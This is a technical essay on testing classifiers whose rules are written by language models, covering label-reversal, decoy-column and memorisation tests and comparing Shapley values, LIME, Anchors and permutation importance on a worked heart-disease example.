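Here s is the probability that the classifier is sound before anyone reads its rules, a is the share of sound classifiers that pass, and b is the share of unsound classifiers that pass. The table compares two checks, using invented numbers.

| | Lenient check | Discriminating check |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of being sound beforehand | 70% | 70% |
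| Sound classifiers that pass | 95% | 90% |
| Unsound classifiers that pass | 85% | 30% |
| Probability of being sound after a pass | 72% | 87.5% |
| Probability of being sound after a failure | 44% | 25% |

The discriminating check passes slightly fewer sound classifiers, yet a pass means much more because few unsound ones get through.

Failing the lenient check is more informative than passing it. A failure lowers the probability that a classifier is sound from 70% to 44%, while a pass raises it by only two points. But failures are rare. Of 1,000 classifiers, 300 would be unsound, and the check would catch only 45 of them. It would also reject 35 sound ones, perhaps because they contain a rule that looks wrong but corrects for another column. A failed check is therefore a good reason to investigate a classifier before deciding whether to discard it.

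Repeating the lenient check does not help much either. Five independent passes would raise the probability from 70% to 80%, but checks by five people reading the same list are not independent. Checks of five lists from the same prompt are not independent either, because the language model draws on the same knowledge to write each list.

Another reply is that the same knowledge makes the rules both sensible and accurate. Han and colleagues found evidence for this when they removed Step 1, in which the language model relates each column to the answer. Average AUC fell by 0.050 at 4 shots and by 0.017 at 64. Removing the column descriptions lowered it by 0.018 and 0.007. These results justify a higher starting probability that FeatLLM classifiers in general are sound. They do not help a reader decide which classifier is unsound, because all of them come from the same prompt.

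The 85% in the table is invented, but a reader can measure the real figure by building classifiers that are unsound by design:

1. Take a copy of the table and shuffle each column separately. The names and the range of values stay the same, but no column has any relation to the answer.
2. Run the whole procedure on the shuffled copy, including the language model calls, and list the top rules.
3. Mix these lists with lists from the real table and have raters judge them all without knowing which is which.

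If raters pass 17 of 20 shuffled lists, the estimate for b is 85%, with a 95% interval from about 62% to 97%. The shuffled lists test whether a sensible list depends on the data at all, while the false cards described earlier test whether raters notice a wrong rule.

### Reversing the labels

Han and colleagues' label-reversal test on Adult addresses the same question, because the swapped training labels gave the language model false evidence. They do not state clearly which labels they used to score the reversed runs. They probably used the true labels, since they conclude that the rules lean toward prior knowledge. An AUC above 0.5 supports that conclusion if the runs were scored against the true labels, but would mean that the rules mostly followed the false examples if they were scored against the reversed ones.

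The last column of the table assumes true labels. It shows where the average falls between one minus the original AUC (rules that only follow the examples) and the original AUC (rules that ignore them).

| Labelled rows | AUC, original labels | AUC, reversed labels | Standard deviation, reversed | Position from examples (0%) to prior knowledge (100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.837 | 0.639 | 0.225 | 71% |
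| 8 | 0.835 | 0.714 | 0.185 | 82% |
| 16 | 0.845 | 0.668 | 0.186 | 74% |
| 32 | 0.842 | 0.659 | 0.186 | 73% |
| 64 | 0.841 | 0.561 | 0.174 | 59% |

The spread is too large to conclude much from the differences between neighbouring rows, though the examples seem to have more influence at 64 shots. If every trial had relied entirely on prior knowledge or entirely on the examples, the standard deviation would have been about 0.31 at 4 shots and 0.34 at 64. The actual standard deviations are lower, so many rule sets probably mixed the two.

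The rule sets near the prior-knowledge end matter most for a domain check, because they would look sensible to a rater even though they contradict the labelled examples in the prompt. Ignoring the examples was right in this experiment because the labels were false. But ignoring them does harm when the usual relationship really is different, as with the Portuguese bank whose younger clients were more likely to subscribe.

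This test is easy to repeat. A reader can generate perhaps twenty rule sets with the correct labels and twenty with swapped labels, then score all of them against the true labels of rows that appeared in no prompt. Plotting each rule set's AUC is better than reporting only the average, since an average near 0.5 could come from forty mediocre rule sets or from one group that scores high and another that scores low. The scores also need to stay unadjusted. In their benchmark, Grushina and colleagues replace any AUC below 0.5 with one minus that value, reasoning that a user could reverse such a classifier's predictions. In a label-reversal test, this would turn 0.16 into 0.84 and make rules that follow the false labels look like rules that ignore them.

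Readers should run the test with the language model they use. How GPT-3.5 weighs its knowledge against the examples is a poor guide to how a current model does, since a current model may notice that the labels look swapped.

### Decoy columns and planted patterns

A column can also have a meaningful name but values unrelated to the person in that row. Han and colleagues created such columns by adding data from other tables to Heart at random, so each heart patient received someone else's values. When the extra columns came from Adult, the census table, only 1–2% of the rules used them. With eight labelled rows, FeatLLM also lost less accuracy than the methods they compared it with.

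When the extra columns came from Myocardial, the table of heart attack patients, 7–8% of the rules used them and FeatLLM's accuracy became unstable. A full classifier with 400 rules would have about 30 based on random values. A cardiologist might well accept these rules, because a history of heart failure, for example, is a sensible reason to expect heart disease. The language model had filtered the columns by what their names meant, which works only if the irrelevant columns sound irrelevant. Han and colleagues expect that with more labelled rows, such as 64, training would reduce the weights of these rules.

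A reader can make a decoy from any column by shuffling its values among the rows and keeping its name. It helps to add a second decoy whose name is unrelated to the task, such as "locker number". If many rules use the first decoy and none use the second, the language model is choosing columns by name. The final weights then show whether training removed the bad rules.

The opposite test is to plant a real pattern and see whether the rules reflect it. *SleuthBench* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026) did this with public tables of 1,000 rows. One version changed the answer column so that it rose to a peak at a middle value of another column and then fell. Another gave one category an unusually high or low average outcome, modelled on the finding that pneumonia patients with asthma died less often. Before any language model saw an altered table, a separate program confirmed that the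 planted pattern was detectable in it. Because the tables had been altered, knowing the originals was not enough to answer the questions.

Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, analysed the tables with Python. They correctly answered 83.8% of questions about data quality, such as which label stood for a missing value, but only 41.9% of questions about how columns affect the outcome. When Jia and colleagues also gave them precomputed summaries and fitted effects, the second figure rose to 68.0%. The models were answering questions, not writing classifiers, but the result suggests that even a capable model may miss what the data contain.

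To adapt the test, a reader can choose a range of column values with no expected effect, such as resting blood pressure from 120 to 130, and change the labels so that nine in ten patients in that range are labelled as having heart disease. The labelled sample must be large enough for the pattern to show up in a simple count, so four rows are too few. If no rule then mentions the range, the list mostly reflects associations the language model learned in training.

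### Hiding the names

If a language model bases its rules on the meaning of column names, removing the names should hurt the classifier's performance. How much appears to depend on how many labelled rows are available.

Qiu and colleagues had four language models classify rows from six newer tables without any labelled examples. They then replaced the column names with numbers and the class names with "Class 0" and "Class 1". Accuracy fell in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the average drop across all 24 was 20.1 percentage points. On Glioma, a table of brain tumours, one model's accuracy fell from 89% to 34%. A fall this large is unsurprising, because without names or examples a model cannot tell which class is which.

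*Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and colleagues, 2024) replaced column names with X1, X2 and so on, and rescaled the numbers so that an age no longer looked like an age. Even with 20 labelled examples, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 9 to 20 points on four real tables that it showed no sign of having memorised.

With 250 labelled rows, CLIPPER was almost as accurate without meaningful names. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the names of datasets, columns, classes and categories with arbitrary identifiers, its average error on eight tables rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. The increase of 1.1 points (standard error 0.2) was consistent across ten repeats.

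| Experiment | Labelled rows | What the language model does | Accuracy lost without names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | 0 | Classifies rows | 20.1 points on average |
| Bordt and colleagues | 20 | Classifies rows | 9 to 20 points |
| Kumar and colleagues | 250 | Writes rules | 1.1 points on average |

The three experiments used different models, tables and methods, so the number of labels may not explain the whole difference. However, Grushina and colleagues found the same trend within one experiment. Giving Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, column names and a task description raised its AUC by 0.137 with no labelled examples, but by only 0.026 with 64. A four-shot FeatLLM classifier therefore probably depends heavily on names, while a CLIPPER classifier trained on hundreds of rows gets most of its accuracy from the data.

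When repeating the test, it is best to remove both the column names and the task description from the prompt. With 64 examples, GPT-4o-mini did worse with either one alone than with neither, so hiding only the names could lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to lost knowledge. Numbers can also reveal what a column measures, since values such as 120 and 80 suggest blood pressure. Rescaling them prevents this.

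Hiding the column names also makes the domain check much better. The language model writes its rules for columns called X1 to X11, and the reader puts the real names and units back before showing the rules to raters. Suppose the model writes "X8 below −0.4" for class 1, which translates to a low maximum heart rate indicating disease. The model could not have chosen that direction because it sounded sensible, so agreement with medical knowledge is independent evidence that the pattern in the labelled rows is real. Unsound classifiers should fail this check far more often than when the names are visible, which would bring it closer to the column with 90% and 30% in the earlier table.

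With four labelled rows, hiding the names removes most of what made the rules useful, and many of the rules will be nonsense. The test is practical with perhaps a hundred rows or more. It checks the data and the rule-writing method, but the deployed classifier, whose rules the language model wrote with the names visible, still needs its own test on held-out rows.

### Tables the language model has already seen

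Agreement between a rule and a public table is less impressive if the language model learned from that table. Bordt and colleagues devised four tests for whether a model has memorised a table, available in the Python package tabmemcheck. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to continue a table from its opening rows, produce the row after a random excerpt, fill in a distinctive value missing from a row, and give just the first piece of the next row. Values such as measurements with many decimal places are almost impossible to guess, so reproducing them exactly is strong evidence of memorisation.

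Both models reproduced the opening rows of all six older public tables in the study. FeatLLM, which used GPT-3.5, was tested on two of these tables, Adult and Diabetes. The models could also fill in distinctive values from random rows of Diabetes, but the tests found no memory of Adult beyond its opening rows.

To test whether memorisation inflated accuracy, Bordt and colleagues first disguised names and ID numbers and changed digits that didn't affect the answer. They then reworded the column names and rounded the numbers. GPT-4's accuracy on Titanic, a table of the ship's passengers, fell from 96% to 82% after the first step. Such changes lowered accuracy on the memorised tables by 6 points on average, while accuracy on newer tables hardly changed. The effect was smaller on FeatLLM's two tables, where GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 3 points on Adult and 4 on Diabetes between the original and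 the reworded version.

Those figures are for a language model that classifies each row directly and might recognise the row. A FeatLLM classifier cannot use a rule such as "age at least 50" to recall a particular patient. But a language model can also memorise a table's overall patterns. Given only the name and columns of a California housing table, GPT-3.5 generated new rows whose correlations matched the real ones. A model that has memorised such patterns could choose a threshold because it works on the test table, and the rule would then do worse on other data.

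Later work found signs of prior exposure that these tests miss. In *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) hid about a fifth of the columns in a row and asked models to pick the true values from five options. They also asked models to identify the one real row among five. Six open-weight models did better than chance on Adult, including five that had reproduced none of its rows when Silvestri and colleagues gave them Bordt and colleagues' tests. Most of the models also beat chance on Titanic, Iris (flower measurements) and a table of credit card defaults.

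A model can beat chance using general knowledge, without having seen the table. The Adult table, for instance, records education both as a category and as a number, so a model could work out one from the other. Silvestri and colleagues therefore compare results on each table with results on altered versions of it, such as one with anonymous names and one with every column resampled separately. A model that does well only on the original probably knows something specific about it.

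A negative test result is only weak evidence that a model has not seen a table. Silvestri and colleagues detected no exposure to Diabetes in any of their models, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but Bordt and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B could reproduce the table's first rows. Both teams warn that their tests may miss tables a model has seen. *Oh LLM, I'm Asking Thee, Please Give Me a Decision Tree* (2024) gives the same warning and reports that 62% of its 13 public tables were partly memorised by at least one model.

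Searching the training data is more direct, but few developers publish it. In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) could do so for Tabula-8B, a language model fine-tuned on millions of tables. They found that one of the tables on which it scored highest, a table on women's employment with 99.6% accuracy, had test rows that were also in the training data. They also found associations, such as which date falls on which weekday, that can reveal an answer even if the row is new. Across two-class tasks, the model's median accuracy was only 2.5 points better than always predicting the most common class, a baseline that belongs in every test described here.

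New data avoid most of these problems, but a recent upload date does not make data new. Han and colleagues count NHANES as new because it joined a public repository after GPT-3.5's training, but NHANES is a long-running government survey whose records and column codes had been online for years. Cultivars, the soybean table, is a better example. FeatLLM's AUC there was 0.56 at four shots and 0.57 at 16, where logistic regression reached 0.60. The language model had little knowledge of the new varieties.

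A model may score lower on new tables because they are harder, not because it had memorised the old ones. Grushina and colleagues checked this by including TabPFN-3 Plus, which learns from labelled rows and does not use text about the task. Its scores on tables released after October 2024 fell by about as much as the language models' scores did, so the researchers attribute the drop mainly to difficulty.

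A developer with private records can best test the rules on a few hundred labelled rows that have never been online or in any prompt. If a sensible rule also holds in those rows, the language model cannot have copied the pattern from them. Where only public data exist, a newer table on the same subject is a reasonable substitute. For example, ACS Income comes from a 2022 American survey and resembles Adult. A reader could write income rules from Adult and score them on ACS Income, after matching the column codes and adjusting the $50,000 threshold for almost three decades of wage growth.

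## Computing quantitative explanations for the same classifier

A domain check relies on people's knowledge of the task, while quantitative explanations measure what the classifier does with a rule or a column and express it as a number, called an attribution. Different methods produce attributions that measure different things, even though the results look interchangeable. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) sort the methods by what a score of zero means. Zero can mean that the model's output never changes with the column, that the column has no statistical relation to the outcome, that a model without the column could predict equally well, or that changing the column in the real world would not change the outcome. They advise against comparing two methods unless zero means the same thing in both.

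The invented classifier below is small enough that most of the methods can be worked out by hand. It predicts heart disease from two columns that are independent of each other.

| Rule | Class | Weight | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angina | yes | 0.9 | 40% |
| Age at least 50 | yes | 0.5 | 65% |
| No angina | no | 0.6 | 60% |
| Age under 50 | no | 0.3 | 35% |

The margin is the "yes" score minus the "no" score, so a positive margin means the classifier predicts disease. A 45-year-old with angina has a margin of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.60. The average margin over all patients is the sum of weight times coverage for the "yes" rules, minus the same sum for the "no" rules: 0.36 + 0.325 − 0.36 − 0.105 = 0.22.

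### Shapley values

Shapley values explain why this patient's margin is 0.60 and not the average of 0.22. They come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the popular method SHAP on them, with the columns as players. The Shapley value of column i is

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

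Here n is the number of columns, and the sum runs over every set S of columns that leaves out column i. v(S) is the average margin when the columns in S have the patient's values and the others vary as they do in the data. The factorials make φ_i the average change in v when column i is revealed, taken over every order of revealing the patient's columns.

Two columns can be revealed in two orders. The average margin starts at 0.22. Revealing angina first raises it to 1.12, and revealing age then lowers it to 0.60. In the other order, age lowers it to −0.30 and angina then raises it to 0.60. Either way, angina contributes +0.90 and age −0.52. These contributions sum to 0.38, the difference between 0.60 and 0.22.

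The order makes no difference because the margin is a plain sum. Let w be a rule's signed weight, positive for "yes" rules and negative for "no" rules. Before anyone looks at the patient, the rule adds w times its coverage s to the average margin. Afterwards it adds w times the rule feature z, which is 1 or 0. The rule's Shapley value is therefore

φ = w × (z − s)

and the values of all rules on one column add up to the value of that column.

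| Rule | w | z | s | w × (z − s) | Column total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angina | 0.9 | 1 | 0.40 | +0.540 | |
| No angina | −0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | +0.360 | angina: +0.90 |
| Age at least 50 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.65 | −0.325 | |
| Age under 50 | −0.3 | 1 | 0.35 | −0.195 | age: −0.52 |

More than half of the age contribution comes from a rule the patient fails. Most patients get 0.5 for being at least 50, and this one does not. A list of only the rules a patient satisfies would omit this part of the contribution.

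Lundberg and Lee give the same formula for any linear model with independent inputs. They state the starting value as the model's constant term, but the contributions add up to the model's output only if they start from the average output. This classifier has no constant term, so starting there would give 0 + 0.38 = 0.38 instead of the output of 0.60. RuleFit uses the absolute value of the same formula to measure importance for a single row.

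The shortcut saves a lot of computing. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that exact Shapley values require going through every subset of columns, and p columns have 2^p subsets. This is manageable for the eleven columns of Heart, which have 2,048 subsets, but infeasible for the 111 columns of Myocardial. With the shortcut, the values for either dataset can be computed in a spreadsheet.

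### Where the shortcut fails

The formula w × (z − s) applies to a sum of separate rules that each use one column, but many systems write rules that combine several columns. Elhadri and colleagues report an average of 2.4 conditions per rule for XNNTab, and one of its rules for Adult combines marital status, education and capital gains. Suppose the heart classifier had a "yes" rule "angina and age at least 50" with a weight of 1. The rule covers 26% of patients and the 45-year-old fails it, so the rule as a whole still contributes −0.26. Dividing that between the columns requires the full definition, which gives +0.195 to angina and −0.455 to age. Angina's contribution is positive because having angina makes the rule more likely to hold, even though the rule does not hold for this patient.

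The classifier gives this patient a 0.646 probability of disease, against an average of 0.545. The exact contributions are +0.208 for angina and −0.107 for age, so angina's contribution is 1.9 times the size of age's, compared with 1.7 times on the margin. The order in which the features are revealed matters slightly, because the probability is not a sum of separate terms for each feature. Angina adds 0.202 if revealed first and 0.214 if revealed second.

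The Shapley values of an average are the average of the Shapley values, so for FeatLLM one can calculate each run's contributions to its own probability and average them over the twenty runs. Averaging the contributions to the margins instead would explain the average margin, which the classifier never uses. If two runs have margins of 4 and −1, the average margin of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.82, but the average of the two probabilities is 0.63.

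Correlated columns are harder to handle because there are two ways to vary the unrevealed columns. The interventional version draws their values without regard to the revealed columns, while the conditional version draws them only from patients who match the revealed values. If 85% of patients with angina are at least 50, the interventional values stay at +0.90 and −0.52, but the conditional values become +1.15 and −0.77, because learning that a patient is 45 now also makes angina less likely.

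*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that only the interventional version guarantees a score of zero for a column the model does not use. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) works out what happens when a table contains a copy of a column. If the heart table also had a column for chest pain on stairs, and it matched the angina column for every patient, the conditional version would give each column a score of 0.56, even though no rule mentions stairs.

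That can help show whether a sensitive attribute affects predictions through other columns. The interventional version is better for describing what the deployed classifier computes, but it can feed the model impossible combinations of values. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on real rows but appear unbiased on the artificial rows that one SHAP method generates. Impossible combinations are not a problem for a margin with one column per rule, because each column contributes the same amount to the sum whatever the other columns contain.

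### LIME and Anchors

LIME estimates how the classifier's output changes around this patient. It makes many altered copies of the patient's row, records the output for each, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. Suppose each copy either keeps the patient's answer on a column or switches to the other answer. Because the margin is an exact sum, LIME without a penalty for complexity recovers the effect of each switch exactly: 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 for having angina, and −(0.5 + 0.3) = −0.8 for being under 50.

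These numbers are closely related to the Shapley values of 0.90 and −0.52. Multiplying LIME's 1.5 by the 60% of patients without angina gives 0.90, and multiplying −0.8 by the 65% who are at least 50 gives −0.52. Shapley values depend on how unusual the patient's answer is, while LIME's numbers do not. If 95% of patients had angina, LIME's number for angina would still be 1.5, but the Shapley value would drop to 0.075.

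When LIME explains probabilities, its numbers also depend on how the user defines "close". Lundberg and Lee call LIME's usual settings heuristic. They derive a way to weight the copies so that the same kind of regression returns Shapley values, and they call this method Kernel SHAP.

Anchors searches for a short condition that nearly always keeps the predicted class the same while the other columns vary. For the 45-year-old, "angina" is enough, because the margin is positive for both younger patients with angina (0.6) and older ones (1.4). An anchor looks like one of the classifier's rules, but it has to settle the class rather than only add a weight. "Age at least 50" is a rule for disease but not an anchor for it, because an older patient without angina has a margin of −0.1.

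### Shuffling a column, deleting a rule

Unlike the methods so far, permutation importance uses the correct answers. It shuffles one column across labelled rows, applies the rules again, and measures how much accuracy falls, usually as an average over many shuffles. The shuffle should apply to the original column, not to a single rule feature, because otherwise some patients would be recorded as both having and not having angina.

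Deleting a rule and leaving the other weights unchanged measures how this classifier would perform without the rule. To measure whether the remaining rules can replace the deleted one, the weights must be retrained. Raskutti and colleagues define importance in this second sense as the lowest error achievable without a column minus the lowest error achievable with it.

The three tests can rank the same rules in three different orders. For example, we can add a fifth rule to the heart classifier, "resting blood pressure above 60" for "yes", with a weight of 0.2. Every patient satisfies this rule. The table gives invented results for 1,000 patients.

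| Patients | Number | With disease | Margin | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angina, at least 50 | 260 | 221 | 1.6 | yes |
| Angina, under 50 | 140 | 112 | 0.8 | yes |
| No angina, at least 50 | 390 | 240 | 0.1 | yes |
| No angina, under 50 | 210 | 84 | −0.7 | no |

The classifier is right about 699 patients. We also assume that the data includes the column for chest pain on stairs, which is identical to the angina column. The developer left out the two rules for chest pain on stairs as duplicates, but the optimiser may use them when it trains again. The next table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the classifier loses in each test.

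| Target | Shuffle the column | Delete, keep the weights | Delete and retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two angina rules | 6.7 | 8.4 | 0 |
| Two age rules | 5.9 | 9.0 | 4.2 |
| Blood pressure rule | 0 | 9.0 | 0 |

Angina ranks first in importance when its values are shuffled, last when its rules are deleted, and level with a useless rule when the classifier is retrained without it. Every patient satisfies the blood pressure rule even after shuffling, so its shuffling score and Shapley value are both zero. But deleting the rule takes 0.2 from every margin, which changes the prediction for all 390 older patients without angina. Of those predictions, 240 were right and 150 were wrong, so the classifier loses a net 90 correct predictions. Retraining makes up for this by raising the weight on age. It also makes up for the loss of the angina rules, because the stairs rules contain the same information.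 Without the stairs column, removing angina would lose 4.2 points, as much as removing age.

All three numbers for angina are correct. The first is useful for a developer who wants to know what happens if the angina column is corrupted in future data, and the last is useful for one who wants to save the cost of recording angina.

Few-shot tasks rarely have enough labels for these tests. With 100 held-out patients, the 8.4-point loss would have a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the ranking of the rules could easily be due to chance. Counting how many predictions change when a rule is removed needs no labels, but it doesn't show whether the rule helps or hurts.

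A deletion test can also check another method's ranking of the columns, by removing them from the highest-ranked down and measuring how quickly the model's confidence in its prediction falls. Chaudhary, Agarwal and Alladi (2026), in *TABSHAP*, ran this test on a language model they had fine-tuned to classify rows directly. They scored each column by how much the model's probabilities changed when they left it out of the prompt, in combination with various other columns. On Adult and a heart disease table, removing columns in order of this score lowered the model's confidence faster than removing them in a random order or in an order taken from a different model, XGBoost.

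This test is fairly easy to pass because the scores and the test both come from leaving columns out of the prompt, while the rival order describes how XGBoost works. The scores also have no direction, so they cannot show whether a high age counted for or against disease. The procedure shifts the scores so that the lowest is always zero, so a score of zero does not mean the column was unused.

Remove and Retrain, a version that retrains the model, avoids judging a model on incomplete rows it never saw in training. But it can make a column look worthless even when the original model relied on it heavily, as the angina rules show.

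### The choice of background rows

The coverage s in the Shapley formula comes from a set of rows called the background data, and a different background gives a different explanation. If we keep the same classifier but compare the same 45-year-old with patients at a heart clinic, where 90% have angina and 85% are at least 50, angina contributes 1.5 × 0.10 = +0.15 and age contributes −0.8 × 0.85 = −0.68. Age is now the main factor, and the patient's margin, which was above the general average of 0.22, is below the clinic's average of 1.13.

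Neither explanation is wrong, but both are hard to interpret if the report omits the background. As with coverage, a large set of unlabelled rows makes a better background than the four labelled ones. The Heart prompt includes no women, so if its patients were the background, the rule "sex is male" would have a Shapley value of zero for every man, whatever its weight.

### When methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use explanation methods at work. Twenty-two almost always apply several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They counted it as disagreement when methods differed on which columns mattered most, how those columns ranked, or which direction they pushed the prediction, but not when only the numbers differed.

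The team turned these complaints into measures, such as the share of the top k columns that two methods have in common and the share that also match in rank or sign. They compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on gradients (how fast the output changes with each input). For a neural network trained on records of 4,937 criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the columns in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was stronger on German Credit, the same loan data as Credit-g, which has 20 columns, while the defendant records have seven.

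Some of this disagreement is expected, because the methods measure different things. In a linear model, the plain gradient is the weight, while another of the four methods multiplies the gradient by the column's value. The results fit this explanation, because the methods fell into two pairs, with close agreement within each pair and poor agreement between them. The methods also disagreed on logistic regression, where anyone can read the weights directly.

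Gradient methods don't work on the original columns of a FeatLLM classifier, because the gradient is zero almost everywhere. For example, changing age from 45.0 to 45.1 doesn't change which rules are satisfied.

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of explanations for the same prediction and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. They chose Kernel SHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it.

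*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, which lets a developer adjust how much the methods disagree. This may produce simpler models that are easier to explain, but two methods can agree and both measure the wrong thing. For a small weighted-rule classifier, it is easier to decide what to measure first and then calculate that one number.

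### Do Shapley values measure importance?

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues argue that Shapley values are a poor general measure of importance, and several of their objections apply to rules. Shapley values explain the gap between a prediction and the average prediction, but the average may not match any actual prediction. The four-rule heart classifier can only produce margins of 1.4, 0.6, −0.1 and −0.9, so no patient has the average of 0.22.

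A positive value also doesn't indicate how changing the feature would change the score. FeatLLM's Heart prompt led to the rule "age 50 to 70" for disease. A 70-year-old would get a positive contribution from this rule, which suggests that the score rises with age, but the contribution would disappear when the patient turned 71.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) make a more radical objection in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*. They found classifiers where an irrelevant column has a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. In their terms, a set of columns is sufficient for a prediction if the class cannot change while those columns keep their values. This is a stricter version of the condition in Anchors, where the class must nearly always stay the same. A column is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set from which no column can be removed without losing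 sufficiency.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, A and B. The model predicts 1 whenever A is 1. When A is 0, it predicts 1.5 if B is 1 and −0.5 if B is 0. For a row where both are 1, A alone determines the prediction, yet A has a Shapley value of 0 and B has 0.25. Revealing A first raises the average prediction from 0.75 to 1, while revealing it after B lowers the average from 1.25 to 1. These two changes cancel out, so A's value is 0.

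This example depends on an interaction, since B matters only when A is 0. When each rule uses only one column, the margin has no interactions, so the same cancellation cannot happen, though it can with rules that join conditions with "and".

In the four-rule heart classifier, an irrelevant feature does have a nonzero Shapley value. Everyone with angina has a positive margin and everyone without it has a negative one, so age never changes the class and is irrelevant by Huang and Marques-Silva's definition. Its Shapley value is −0.52, which would be wrong to read as an effect on the decision. Age does affect the score, since a patient with angina has a 0.80 probability of disease if older and 0.65 if younger.

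In *The Explanation Game* (2025), Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé attribute SHAP's errors to the payoff it uses, not to Shapley values themselves. They replace it with a payoff of 1 for any set of columns that is sufficient for the class and 0 for any other set. For the 45-year-old, the corrected scores are 1 for angina and 0 for age, which matches their definition.

A weakness of the corrected scores is that they depend on the classifier's decision threshold. If the hospital acts only on probabilities above two thirds, the 45-year-old, at 0.65, falls below the threshold. Being under 50 is enough to keep a patient below it, with or without angina, so the scores change to 0 for angina and 1 for age. The rules and weights haven't changed, and neither have the ordinary Shapley values of the margin. The corrected scores are therefore suited to questions about the decision, and the ordinary Shapley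 values to questions about the margin.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the two kinds of ranking on eleven datasets, using an overlap measure that equals 1 for identical lists. The average overlap was 0.84 for a decision tree on Iris, 0.37 for logistic regression on Adult, and 0 for a neural network on handwritten digits. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation, which fits the digits result much better than the Iris one. They also quote a defence of SHAP based on its more than 34,000 citations and its role in discoveries published in leading journals, and reply that popularity does not establish rigour. That is a fair reply, but low overlap does not show which ranking is wrong. A stronger defence of SHAP is that its scores accurately measure something narrower than many users have in mind.

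### Why a domain check is still necessary

None of these methods tests whether a relation makes sense in the domain. In NHANES, the label "senior" comes directly from the age column, so every method would probably rank age near the top. That ranking would describe the classifier correctly, but it would not reveal that the column contains the answer. In Heart, the Shapley value of "cholesterol below 200" would correctly show that a recorded cholesterol of 0 pushes the score toward "no disease", but not that 0 means a missing measurement. Permutation importance might at least show that shuffling the column raises accuracy, but not why.

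People sometimes use domain knowledge to check the attributions instead of the rules. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues describe fieldwork by Passi and Jackson at a company where managers declared a model useful because its most important columns matched their business intuition. When some columns didn't match, a data scientist explained that models use complex mathematics to find things people may not understand. That explanation would excuse any mismatch, so no list of columns could have counted against the model.

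A list of important columns is also easier to approve than a list of rules because it usually omits thresholds and often omits directions. It would therefore not show a mistake like the one in Bank's age rules.

The table compares the domain check with each method.

| Method | Question answered | Data needed | Faults it can catch | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain check | Does the rule fit what people know about the task? | Rules, column descriptions, informed raters | Strange directions, wrong units, possible leakage | Plausible rules that the data contradict; rules with no influence |
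| Shapley values | How far does each column move this row's output from the average? | Classifier, unlabelled background rows | Unexpected influence; short lists that omit most of a prediction | Influential rules that are false; rules that act as constants |
| LIME | How does the output change around this row? | Classifier, altered copies of the row | Unexpected effects near one row | False rules; how common the row's values are |
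| Anchors | Which conditions nearly always keep the class the same? | Classifier, altered copies of the row | Decisions that rest on a single condition | False rules; changes in probability that leave the class the same |
| Permutation importance | How much does accuracy depend on this column? | Classifier, held-out labelled rows | Columns that do not help or do harm | Leakage; rules that act as constants; reliance spread over copies |
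| Deletion, weights kept | How would this classifier perform without the rule? | Classifier, held-out labelled rows | Harmful rules; rules that act as constants | Leakage; whether other rules could take over |
| Deletion, retrained | Can the other rules replace this one? | Training rows and held-out labelled rows | Redundant rules | Leakage; the deployed classifier's reliance on a replaceable rule |

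## Experiments comparing stated reasons with measured importance

Researchers can also use attributions to test a readable account of how a classifier works. They measure which columns affect the predictions and compare the results with the account. In most published experiments of this kind, the language model makes each prediction itself, so the results show whether its accounts match how it makes predictions. They are only indirect evidence about a weighted-rule classifier, whose scores anyone can recompute from the rules and weights.

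These experiments are indirectly connected to Step 1 of FeatLLM's prompt, where the language model states how each column relates to the answer. Some of them ask a model nearly the same question and then check whether its own predictions follow the relations it stated.

### Small models on financial tables

AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, tested four small open models from 2024 on three financial tasks. The models had to predict which of 7,027 Polish companies would go bankrupt within a year, which of 79,206 loans borrowers would repay, and which of 23,001 finance employees in Hong Kong would have their licence expire in the next month. Each model received one row at a time, with no labelled examples, and returned a probability.

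In a separate prompt, the team named one column and asked the model whether its effect on the classification would be positive, negative or neutral. To find the actual direction, they calculated Shapley values for 250 rows per table and correlated each numeric column's values with its Shapley values. A correlation above 0.1 counted as positive, one below −0.1 as negative, and anything between as neutral. Random guessing among the three answers would match the actual direction 33% of the time.

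| Model | Average AUC | Match, answer only | Match, answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.64 | 50% | 57% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.53 | 46% | 47% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 29% | 37% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.55 | 25% | 29% |

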